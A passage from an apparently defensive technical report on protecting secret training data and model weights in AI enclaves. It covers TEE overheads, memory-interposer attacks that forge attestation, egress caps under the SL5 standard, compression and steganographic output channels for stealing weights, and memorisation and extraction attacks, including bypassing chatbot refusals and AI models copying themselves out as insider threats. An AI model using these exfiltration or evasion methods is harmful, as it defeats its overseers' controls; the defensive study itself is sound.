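| Asad and Grunseid | About 43 billion weights, only some of them active at a time | 8 B200s | 11% longer (2.40 seconds instead of 2.16) |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, default settings | 4 GPUs, emulated | 41.6 times as long |
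| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, tuned settings | 4 GPUs, emulated | About 3 times as long |

Both studies attribute most of the slowdown to traffic between GPUs. In the emulation, GPT-2 XL exchanged its weight adjustments in 142 rounds per training step. Each round among *n* GPUs took 4 × (*n* − 1) encryption or decryption operations, so four GPUs needed 142 × 12 = 1,704 operations per step. Bundling the adjustments into fewer, larger transfers removed most of the delay. Blackwell instead encrypts NVLink traffic with a nearly constant overhead per byte, which reduced the link's speed by 10 to 18% in most of Asad and Grunseid's tests. Their results are therefore a better guide for buying new hardware, while the emulation mainly shows how badly software designed for unprotected GPUs can perform.

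At a 13% slowdown, a three-week run on one such server takes almost three days longer. With GPUs at $2 an hour, the extra time costs about $1,050, a small price for keeping the provider's administrators out of the data. The protected mode also disables detailed performance measurements that engineers use, because they could reveal what is in memory.

These figures may not hold for larger models. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight has about 1.5 terabytes. The agency could probably fit its trillion-weight base model on one server and train the adapter there if it rounded the frozen weights to 8 bits. Training all the weights takes about 14 terabytes, so it needs at least ten servers.

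Neither study measured protected training across several servers. Network cards can usually read GPU memory directly, but the protected mode blocks this, so data have to pass through both hosts' processors. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted path between a GPU and its host carries about 10 gigabytes a second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit network link can handle. A new standard for connecting devices to TEEs should eventually restore direct access. Until then, an agency should do a short test run on several servers before it commits to a schedule.

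How much enclave protection slows a finished model is a poor guide to how much it slows training. On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with standard software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 11.5 to 20.2% on a single H100 under load. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traced the slowdown on two Blackwell systems to the encrypted data path rather than the GPU. A supplier who advertises a 2% slowdown is probably describing a well-tuned system running a finished model.

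### Three attacks with cheap hardware

In late 2025 researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on TEEs that require physical access to the server. The attacker installs an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and the motherboard that can observe or alter the traffic between processor and memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Server memory | What it broke |
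|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | The secrecy of memory under Intel SGX, and the protections of AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Attestation for Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Attestation for Intel SGX and TDX, and through it Nvidia's; secret keys under AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM is an attack that redirects memory addresses. Researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities used it to read and write memory that SGX was supposed to protect. Intel and AMD had countered BadRAM, a related attack the team published in 2024, with software fixes, but Battering RAM exploits a weakness that remained in the hardware design.

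The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only observe memory traffic. The processors they target encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way every time, so an attacker can learn which encrypted pattern stands for which value. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that an earlier version of SGX avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption so that SGX could protect a terabyte.

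SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that this was enough to extract the key that signs SGX's attestation documents. TEE.fail did the same for TDX, on a fully updated machine. The TEE.fail attackers also controlled the server's operating system, but a TEE is supposed to withstand that.

A stolen signing key does more damage than the exposure of one server's memory. Its holder can forge attestation documents for any computer, including one with no protection, and a key service that accepts these documents will release the data. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running their programs entirely outside a TEE, partly by presenting another computer's GPU evidence as their own.

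The chip makers replied that their products were not designed to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

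The companies are right that their documents exclude these attacks, but many customers use TEEs because they don't trust whoever runs the server. The attacks also undermine a common argument that physical access can be ignored because exploiting it takes an expensive laboratory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

### Why an enclave needs both rooms and TEEs

A TEE keeps administrators and malicious system software from reading the data, but it can't keep strangers away from the memory modules. An agency that relies on a TEE in an unguarded building is exposed to anyone with $1,000 of equipment and enough time alone with a server. A guarded room keeps strangers out, but an agency that relies on the room alone has to trust every administrator, because walls don't stop people who already have a login.

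Repair technicians are difficult to guard against because they have a legitimate reason to open servers and replace memory. Their escorts should know what a normal memory module looks like, and staff should inspect new parts before installing them. The SL5 standard recommends X-ray examination and electrical tests for critical hardware.

Guarding its own servers doesn't fully protect the agency. An attacker could buy a server with a genuine Intel processor, extract its signing key at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine. If the attacker can reach the key service over a network and the service accepts any genuine processor, it will send him the key to the field reports without his going near the agency's building. The service should therefore accept only processors on a list of individual chips that the agency knows are in its guarded rooms. Chuang and colleagues report that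 several blockchain projects are adopting such lists, or checks on where a machine is located. An agency that owns its servers can keep a list more easily because it can record each processor on delivery.

### A verified program can still produce a leaky model

Attestation shows which program started, and memory encryption hides the data from the operator. Neither provides any information about what the trained model contains.

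A malicious library that passes the audit becomes part of the approved image. The startup value therefore matches the one on record, the key service releases the key, and the library can still hide field reports in the adapter. NVIDIA acknowledges that its design verifies which software runs but doesn't prevent flaws within that software. The TEE also hides the library from monitoring tools on the host, which can't read the job's memory.

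Tighter limits on the training code would help, and researchers have built a system, DLBox, that uses a TEE to impose them. But code that isn't designed to leak data can also leave readable traces of the reports in the weights.

The TEE can still help the agency decide whether to release the adapter. The approved program could sign a statement that links the hashes of the code, the dataset and the finished adapter. Reviewers would then know that nobody had swapped the adapter or trained it on other data. But the signature would not show whether the adapter had only learned to write summaries or could also recite the reports word for word.

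## Capping how much can leave

A bandwidth cap limits how much data may leave the enclave in a given time, whereas an allowlist limits where data may go. The cap works because a leading AI model's weights fill terabytes, but most of what people legitimately need from a model, such as text, is far smaller. If every route out is slow, even a thief who controls all the servers inside can only copy the weights out slowly.

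The waiting time follows from one division:

time = size ÷ rate.

Under a limit of 1 megabyte a second, copying out the 2-terabyte weights of a trillion-weight model takes about 23 days, compared with 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit link. People who only read text would hardly notice the limit, since 1 megabyte holds about 170,000 English words.

The cap has to apply to the enclave's total outgoing traffic. If each of 10,000 servers may send 1 megabyte a second, together they can send a 2-terabyte model in 200 seconds by each sending a different piece. The limit should also be set by hardware, such as a slow network link, because an intruder with an administrator's password can raise a limit set in software.

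### The SL5 standard and its Weight Enclaves

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on a hardware cap on how much data can leave to protect model weights even if an intruder gets past every other defence. Lisa Thiergart, Philip Reiner and four co-authors published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators take part in its technical work. The task force wants AI companies to be able to adopt this level of security within six months of deciding to. It is planning for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

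The draft mainly concerns an AI company that is close to automating its own research. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so a tight cap would be easier to accept. The draft also treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, and a cap slows them exactly as much as it slows a human thief.

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, can span several sites but has no connection to any outside network. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

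The Weight Enclaves are inside this network. They hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to the weights, whether to train a model, run it or study its inner workings. Each enclave is in a single building, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. The enclaves run only tested and signed code. AI models also design and write their own experiments, which run outside the enclaves on confined machines in the wider network because nobody could review all that code in time.

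A hardware cap limits how fast data can leave each Weight Enclave. The draft gives no figure for the cap, so each organisation has to choose a rate low enough that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects. A company with several Weight Enclaves should add their limits together, because a thief could take a different part of the same model from each.

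Researchers can stay under the cap by releasing only the model's final answers, without its intermediate reasoning, or by combining thousands of test results into a few averages. They could also have the protected model write only a general plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside turn it into code. These measures also reduce how much data a thief can hide in normal traffic.

### The cost to training across several sites

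Large AI companies increasingly want to train one model in several data centres at once, and the cap makes this very difficult. Each site trains on its own share of the data and then has to combine its weight adjustments with those from the other sites. For a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, the adjustments come to 2 terabytes per exchange.

In conventional training, sites exchange adjustments to the model at every step. If a step takes 15 seconds, the link between two sites has to carry about 133 gigabytes a second, which is 133,000 times a cap of 1 megabyte a second. Compressing the adjustments would help, but not nearly enough. The SL5 draft requires transfers above the cap to travel on encrypted drives. With one delivery a day, each site would train alone for 5,760 steps before it received the others' results, and by then the copies of the model might have drifted too far apart to combine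 well.

The drafters acknowledge that such training may be infeasible or require methods quite unlike today's, and they have asked for evidence on whether a fast long-distance link could be made safe instead. The answer doesn't matter to an agency that trains an adapter in one building, but it could determine whether a company whose largest runs no longer fit in one building can afford SL5.

### What Anthropic and other companies have disclosed

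Anthropic announced its first egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and more experimental than the rest of its more than 100 new security measures. The limits restrict traffic out of the environments that hold model weights, and an unusual amount of traffic can trigger a block. They evidently weren't yet low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed, but Anthropic expected them to get there "over time".

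Before Anthropic's staff could set a limit, they had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why, which immediately helped them detect attacks. Any agency that tries to cap its traffic will probably have the same experience, and may find connections that nobody can explain.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls on its weights. It said they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than the goal it set in 2025. The August 2026 report still listed them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the document on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps.

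Neither the 2025 report nor the February list gives a rate. Keeping the rate secret denies thieves a useful number, but it also means outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

Anthropic's protections at this level also do not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom the February report defines as people with standing access to systems that process the weights, or the ability to request temporary access. Most engineers in a training enclave fit this definition.

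The 2025 report presented egress limits as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much they would slow its staff down. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes seem to have made the company more optimistic, but it hasn't published the slowdown it measured.

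OpenAI's security chief, Google DeepMind's former security chief and several Anthropic employees contributed to the SL5 draft. According to the draft, contributing doesn't imply endorsement, so their involvement is evidence that security experts at these companies take the idea seriously, but not that any of the companies caps its traffic.

### How small stolen weights can get

The 23-day estimate assumes that the thief takes the weights at full size. Engineers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those versions must work immediately and run fast. A thief can compress the weights further, because they can repair a badly damaged copy later.

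In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They divided a model's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of standard patterns, so they had to store little more than the list and a reference for each group. They then rebuilt the model and trained it briefly on public text to repair the damage. For the smaller of their two main test models, this took 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training text.

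They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
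| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The small model lost only 1.6 points when compressed 14-fold. At the same size, a leading compression method designed for everyday use left it no better than guessing. A model with random weights also scored at chance after the same repair training, so the compressed model's ability came from its weights and not from the repair.

The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at an 11-fold reduction. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference, but the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of size. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because compressing Llama-3-70B's weights 160-fold changed them very little. They didn't test whether the compressed model still worked, so the 160-fold figure is a reason for concern but doesn't show that such compression is practical.

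The team then estimated what compression would do to a theft from a public chatbot with 100 million daily users. In this scenario the thief controls the server but can send data out only by hiding it in ordinary answers to accounts she owns. The time in days is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits an average account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief uses, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The model has 1.8 trillion weights. With the highest values they considered plausible, 200,000 accounts and a tenth of each answer, the formula gives these times:

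| What the service sends to users | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

This is the basis for the paper's main finding that compression can cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days. The finding depends on a 32-fold reduction, but Qwen2-1.5B lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing at only 28-fold. A thief would get a noticeably worse model or have to spend more on repairing it. The estimate also assumes a fixed 0.1% chance of detection per day, however fast the thief works, but a faster theft should be easier to notice.

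Even so, an organisation should set its cap by the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing. If the 2-terabyte model in the example is reduced 32-fold, it shrinks to 62.5 gigabytes, and a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second could export it in 17 hours instead of 23 days. Making the theft take 90 days would require a cap of about 8 kilobytes a second. That allows about 1,300 words a second, which is plenty for a few hundred researchers reading text, but perhaps not for thousands of AI agents exchanging it.

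A public chatbot can't use such a low cap. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out 3 terabytes daily, more than the entire model. The second table suggests that allowing only text is an easier way to slow theft than fighting compression. Allowing images as well as text makes the theft about 50 times faster, a larger effect than compression has, so a text-only enclave can have a much stricter cap.

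Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, failed because a thief can convert the pieces back to a common arrangement. Their favourite defence was a hidden watermark that records where and when each copy was made, which can help trace a stolen model but doesn't slow the theft. The watermark took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived a short round of further training, but they didn't test it against anyone trying to remove it.

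### Checking that the answers are genuine

If the cap can't go any lower, the defender can instead reduce how much of the permitted traffic a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) does this by repeating some of the model's computations on a separate, trusted machine.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), then picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. A second run with the same model, prompt and seed should pick nearly the same tokens. To hide data in its answers, a hijacked server has to pick different tokens from the ones an honest server would.

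The system logs each prompt, answer and seed, and the trusted machine checks a random sample. It can process a prompt and its finished answer together and compare all the tokens at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the answer again one token at a time.

Honest runs don't match perfectly, because graphics chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens were almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. The checker therefore estimates how likely each token was under this variation and flags tokens that rounding differences can't plausibly explain. A careful thief can still hide data, but only in the few places where an honest server's output might also have varied.

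Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it cut the information a thief could send out to less than 0.5% of what she could have sent otherwise. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends 1 terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. They hope the model would be out of date by then.

The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. An organisation would need to know which is right, since a 1% rate means 100 times as many false alarms to investigate.

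Compression also undoes much of the gain. If the thief first shrinks the 1-terabyte model 32-fold, the theft takes about six days instead of 200. Neither study tested the two methods together, but both treat the time as proportional to the amount of data, so this estimate should be roughly right. A defender would need both the check and a low cap.

The guarantee also requires that the checking machine be uncompromised, that nobody alter the logs, and that the thief be unable to predict which answers will be checked. She must also have no other way to get data out, such as hiding a signal in the timing of the answers or carrying out a drive. An enclave with locked racks and closed ports comes closer to meeting these conditions than an ordinary data centre.

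Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, has begun to put the idea into practice. In October 2026, it reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building the prototype, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't said how much hidden data the prototype would still let through.

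### Where the cap stops working

All these calculations depend on the protected object being very large. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* states this assumption openly: the models must be much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and where they aren't, an organisation needs other controls. The hypothetical agency's field reports break the assumption. Here is how long each item takes to leave at the two rates worked out above:

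| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 8 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An informant's name | 12 bytes | 12 millionths of a second | 1.5 thousandths of a second |
| One field report | 3 KB | 3 thousandths of a second | 0.4 seconds |
| All the field reports, compressed | 2 GB | 33 minutes | 3 days |
| An adapter | 8 GB | 2.2 hours | 12 days |
| The weights, compressed 32 times | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | 90 days |
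| The weights at full size | 2 TB | 23 days | 8 years |

The stricter cap gives the agency a reasonable chance of catching someone stealing the whole archive, if somebody checks the traffic records at least once a day. It does not protect a single report. To delay the loss of one report by a month, the agency would have to cap the enclave at about 100 bytes a day, roughly one sentence, and a name would still get out within hours.

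Delaying a theft also protects secrets less than it protects models. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, so it may be worthless if stealing it takes two years. But an informant can remain in danger for decades, so a leak that takes years can still harm them.

Checking the answers doesn't solve this problem either. If the model learned an informant's name in training and gives it in reply to a question, the trusted machine repeats the calculation, gets the same name and passes the answer as genuine. Rinberg and colleagues note that their method likewise doesn't protect weights if the model is meant to reveal them.

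The cap fails most completely when the agency wants to release the trained model itself. The agency then has to raise the limit or send a drive to let out 8 gigabytes for an adapter, or 2 terabytes for a full set of weights. The adapter alone is four times the size of the compressed archive, so a rate low enough to protect the reports would also block the model that the enclave was built to produce.

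The agency can still keep a low cap on everything else and make a separate exception for each release, limited to one approved file identified by its hash. At 1 megabyte a second, a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take more than five months to transfer, so the cap keeps the other checkpoints in. It also forces large files through a single exit where someone can examine them.

Making the approved file smaller can still leave room for a large leak. If the engineers train the adapter with *r* = 1 instead of 16, it shrinks from 8 gigabytes to half a gigabyte and will probably learn the task less well. Half a gigabyte can still hold a quarter of the compressed archive, or about 500,000 field reports.

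## What a trained model retains and who can read it out

Even if an agency trains a model with non-malicious code in a closed enclave, the resulting model file can reproduce some of the agency's reports. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning the weights retain specific training examples that someone can later recover.

Models memorize specific details because training rewards correct prediction of the next token. General patterns are enough to predict most tokens. Once the weights capture how analysts usually describe a convoy, for example, that pattern helps predict the text of thousands of reports. It doesn't help predict a code name or an informant's surname, because nothing else in the language implies them. Training can reduce the error on such a token only by storing it, so the details that are hardest to guess most need to be stored.

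### Rare, repeated and distinctive text

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the best-known early demonstration that a language model can reproduce its training data. They had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, picked 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and found that 604 were word-for-word copies of training data. One contained a person's name, address and phone number. Two years later, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and another team found that memorisation increases when the model is larger, when a passage occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. A model with 6 billion weights had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

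Models can also memorise text that isn't repeated in their training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed every duplicate from a collection of mostly English web text and trained a small model on it. The passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. Of the twenty most memorised passages, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could complete one Japanese passage from its first token. Research on multilingual models has similarly found that, within a group of similar languages, those with less training text tend to be memorised more, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

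An intelligence archive is full of such text. Transliterated names, grid references and cover names are rare, and a productive informant's name may also recur in hundreds of reports.

### Measuring extraction

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. This yields a yes or a no. But most systems pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. A finer version of the test calculates the probability of the correct continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

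*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, the product *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so someone would need roughly 200 attempts to get the whole passage.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this test to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%. To check that they weren't counting lucky guesses, they also ran the test on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage in these books came close to the threshold.

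Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the wider collection. But it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and the team extracted an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel by prompting the model with the book's first few words. They could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same collection. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found that extraction from a related model rises with a book's popularity, probably because popular books have more copies online.

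Average memorization can therefore be low even when a model has memorized almost all of one document. An agency would care most about whichever of its documents the model memorized most fully.

The test assumes that the attacker already has the start of the passage. A stranger wouldn't have the first 50 tokens of a secret report, but official reports often open with a standard header, and a colleague who knows the form, the date and the unit could probably write most of that header. Cooper and colleagues could extract more of each book when they gave the models more context, up to 800 tokens, though they still couldn't extract large parts of most books.

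### Safeguards leave the text in place

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text and often filter the answers as well. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how well this worked on four commercial systems. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for the continuation and kept asking. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

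| Model | Share of the book extracted | Had to bypass safeguards first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The team used different settings for each system, so the table doesn't rank the companies. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books tested recovered 10% or less. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may refuse more reliably, but a refusal changes only the model's answer, not what its weights contain. Claude's weights already contained the 95.8% that was recovered, and a fairly simple attack defeated the safeguards protecting it.

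Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals by training the model further. Ma and colleagues confirmed that this restores memorised text in the output of a version of Llama 3.1 that its makers had trained to withhold it, and traced the effect to changes in a tiny fraction of the weights.

How people get access to a model therefore matters a great deal. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who receive a model's weights can copy and examine them without limit, and nobody can take the weights back. If people can only query the model through a service, the operator can log and limit their questions and shut the service down, although users keep the answers they already have.

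### Membership inference

An attacker can also learn that a document was in a model's training data even if the model reproduces none of it. This attack, called membership inference, usually works because a model predicts text from its training data better than similar text from elsewhere. The attacker runs the document through the model, measures the prediction error and guesses that the document was in the training data if the error is low. The attacker must already have the document, or a good guess at it, but confirming that it was used can still be useful. For example, a foreign service that suspects the agency of holding one of its cables could test the cable's text.

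Morris and colleagues found that membership inference, which tests whether a given passage was in the training data, was easier than extraction in every case they tried. In some cases it scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though they couldn't extract anything. The attack gets weaker as the training set grows relative to the model. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, it scored 0.96 when they trained on 19 million passages of 64 tokens and 0.55 when they trained on 171 million.

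By the same scaling, Morris and colleagues estimate that the attack can't reliably detect whether an average document was used to train today's large general models. The agency's archive is much smaller than those models' training sets. Its 6 gigabytes make about 23 million such passages, close to the size of the set on which the attack worked best. The comparison is rough, because the researchers trained their models from scratch and the agency would adapt an existing one.

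### How much the weights can hold

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues needed text with no patterns to learn, so they built sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Choosing one of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. A model that wasn't trained on a sequence can't encode it in fewer bits. If the trained model can encode it in 300, its weights must hold the other 404.

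They trained models on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that gives

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

The agency's archive compresses to about 2 gigabytes, so in principle it would fit. The same figure gives 450 gigabytes for the trillion-weight base model.

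Other experiments find different capacities per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the usual range at 2 to 4 bits, and the lower figure comes from a study of invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits when small models had to memorise random labels. The 3.6-gigabyte estimate could therefore be 0.8 or 4 gigabytes instead, depending on the task and the model.

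The capacity figure is best treated as an upper limit for a model that an honest team trains in the usual way. Ordinary training uses much of the weights' capacity for grammar, facts and skills that aren't specific to any document, and it stops long before the rest is full. The weights can physically hold more than this figure. Morris and colleagues call their measurement a lower bound on what the weights could hold, since a better training method might store more. Each weight occupies 16 bits on disk, and someone who deliberately writes data into the file can use far more of those bits than training does.

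Capacity also does not predict what anyone can extract. The 404 stored bits in the example make the sequence easier to guess, but the remaining 300 bits of uncertainty are too many for anyone to guess. A model may hold a little information about each of a million reports without reproducing any of them.

The figure is most useful for comparing training jobs. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room for about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model can store at most a tiny fraction of its training text, and Morris and colleagues found that training shifts from storing examples to learning general patterns once the capacity is full. The agency's archive has roughly 1.5 billion tokens, so a model of the same size would have room for 19 bits per token, more than the text contains. The capacity limit that protects most of the web pages in a general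 model's training data therefore won't protect the agency's reports.

### What small private datasets leave behind

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the capacity test with low-rank adapters on small models. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight, less than the 3.95 bits they measured when they trained a whole model. By their estimate, a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold at least 10 megabytes, enough for about 10,000 compressed field reports. The agency's 8-gigabyte adapter has 4 billion weights. If the same rates apply at that size, which nobody has tested, it could hold 1 to 1.7 gigabytes, or between half and most of the compressed archive.

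Normal training uses very little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on the same 2,000 addition problems three times over. The adapter could store millions of bits, but it mostly learned to add and stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems.

The results were different for secrets that no rule can predict. The team planted invented eight-digit identifiers in a set of personnel records, some once and some several times. The last column shows the approximate odds of guessing an identifier in one try, calculated from the team's measurements.

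| Times in the training data | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Odds of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The adapter processed the identifier only 48 times, since the data held 16 copies and training made three passes. Before training, an agency can delete duplicate reports, replace names and identifiers with invented ones, and plan fewer passes over the data. These steps reduce the risk most for people who appear in many reports.

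The training method also affects what a model retains. Tan and colleagues tried a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the program rewards the correct ones. The adapter stored none of the planted secrets, because the model almost never guessed one and so earned no reward for it. An agency could use this method for skills that a program can score. The result is encouraging, but it is too limited to base policy on because the experiment covered only one model with half a billion weights and two artificial tasks.

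Adapters may also retain less of a document than their performance suggests. *Mostly Reading* (2026) tested adapters that each specialised in one document. With the document in the prompt, even an adapter trained only on questions about it did well. Without the document, that adapter recalled less than the base model, and adapters trained on the full text improved on the base model's score by only 0.094. The agency therefore has to test retention by asking its model about reports that aren't in the prompt, because a model can summarise a report in the prompt well without having retained it.

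### Checkpoints, gradients and other files

Some model files contain training records in plain form. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, warn about two older kinds of model that are still common in medical research, nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines. Both make predictions by comparing a new case with stored ones, so the saved file includes patients' records, which a researcher may export without realising it. They also note that settings saved with a model can include the names of the dataset's variables, which may be sensitive too.

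**Checkpoints.** A checkpoint carries the same risk as the final weights, and two checkpoints together carry more. In 2020 Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues at Microsoft showed that someone who compares a language model before and after an update can learn details of the text added in the update. The AI company in the Pentagon's plan has the base model, so if it got the adapter back, it could make this comparison by looking for passages that become much more likely when the adapter is switched on.

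**Gradients.** A gradient is the set of adjustments that the program calculates from one batch of training text. It can give away the text quite directly. Suppose a layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers *x*, by a matrix of weights. For a single token, the gradient of that matrix is

δ × *x*ᵀ,

where δ is a list of error signals. Each row of the result is *x* multiplied by a different number, so one nonzero row reveals *x* up to its scale. In the first layer, *x* stands for a particular token, and anyone with the model can look up which.

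A real batch adds up the gradients of many tokens, which makes recovering the text harder but not necessarily impossible. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed images and short texts from gradients in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. By 2024, Ivo Petrov and colleagues had recovered the exact text of batches of up to 128 sequences with a method called DAGER. It works best when the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs, typically a few thousand. Large training runs use batches of millions of tokens, so small adapter runs are probably more exposed. Training programs normally discard gradients after use, but gradients cross the network when several sites train a model together, and an engineer may save some to investigate a fault.

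**Optimizer state.** One of the running averages that Adam keeps for each weight mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients. A full checkpoint includes this average, so anyone who steals the checkpoint also gets a blend of gradients from the final batches. Published attacks mostly start from a single gradient, so it isn't clear how much training data anyone could recover from the blend. Staff can avoid this risk by deleting the optimizer state when training ends, since the finished model runs without it.

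**Embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and search systems use it to find similar passages. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a model to turn these anonymous-looking numbers back into text. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and it could recover patients' names from embeddings of clinical notes. An index of embeddings therefore needs the same label and protections as the documents behind it.

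**Logs and evaluation samples.** These can reveal records without any attack. Staff should check logs for error messages that quote records. They should also check files of test results, which for a summarising model normally contain the original reports next to the summaries.

### Leaks to the next department

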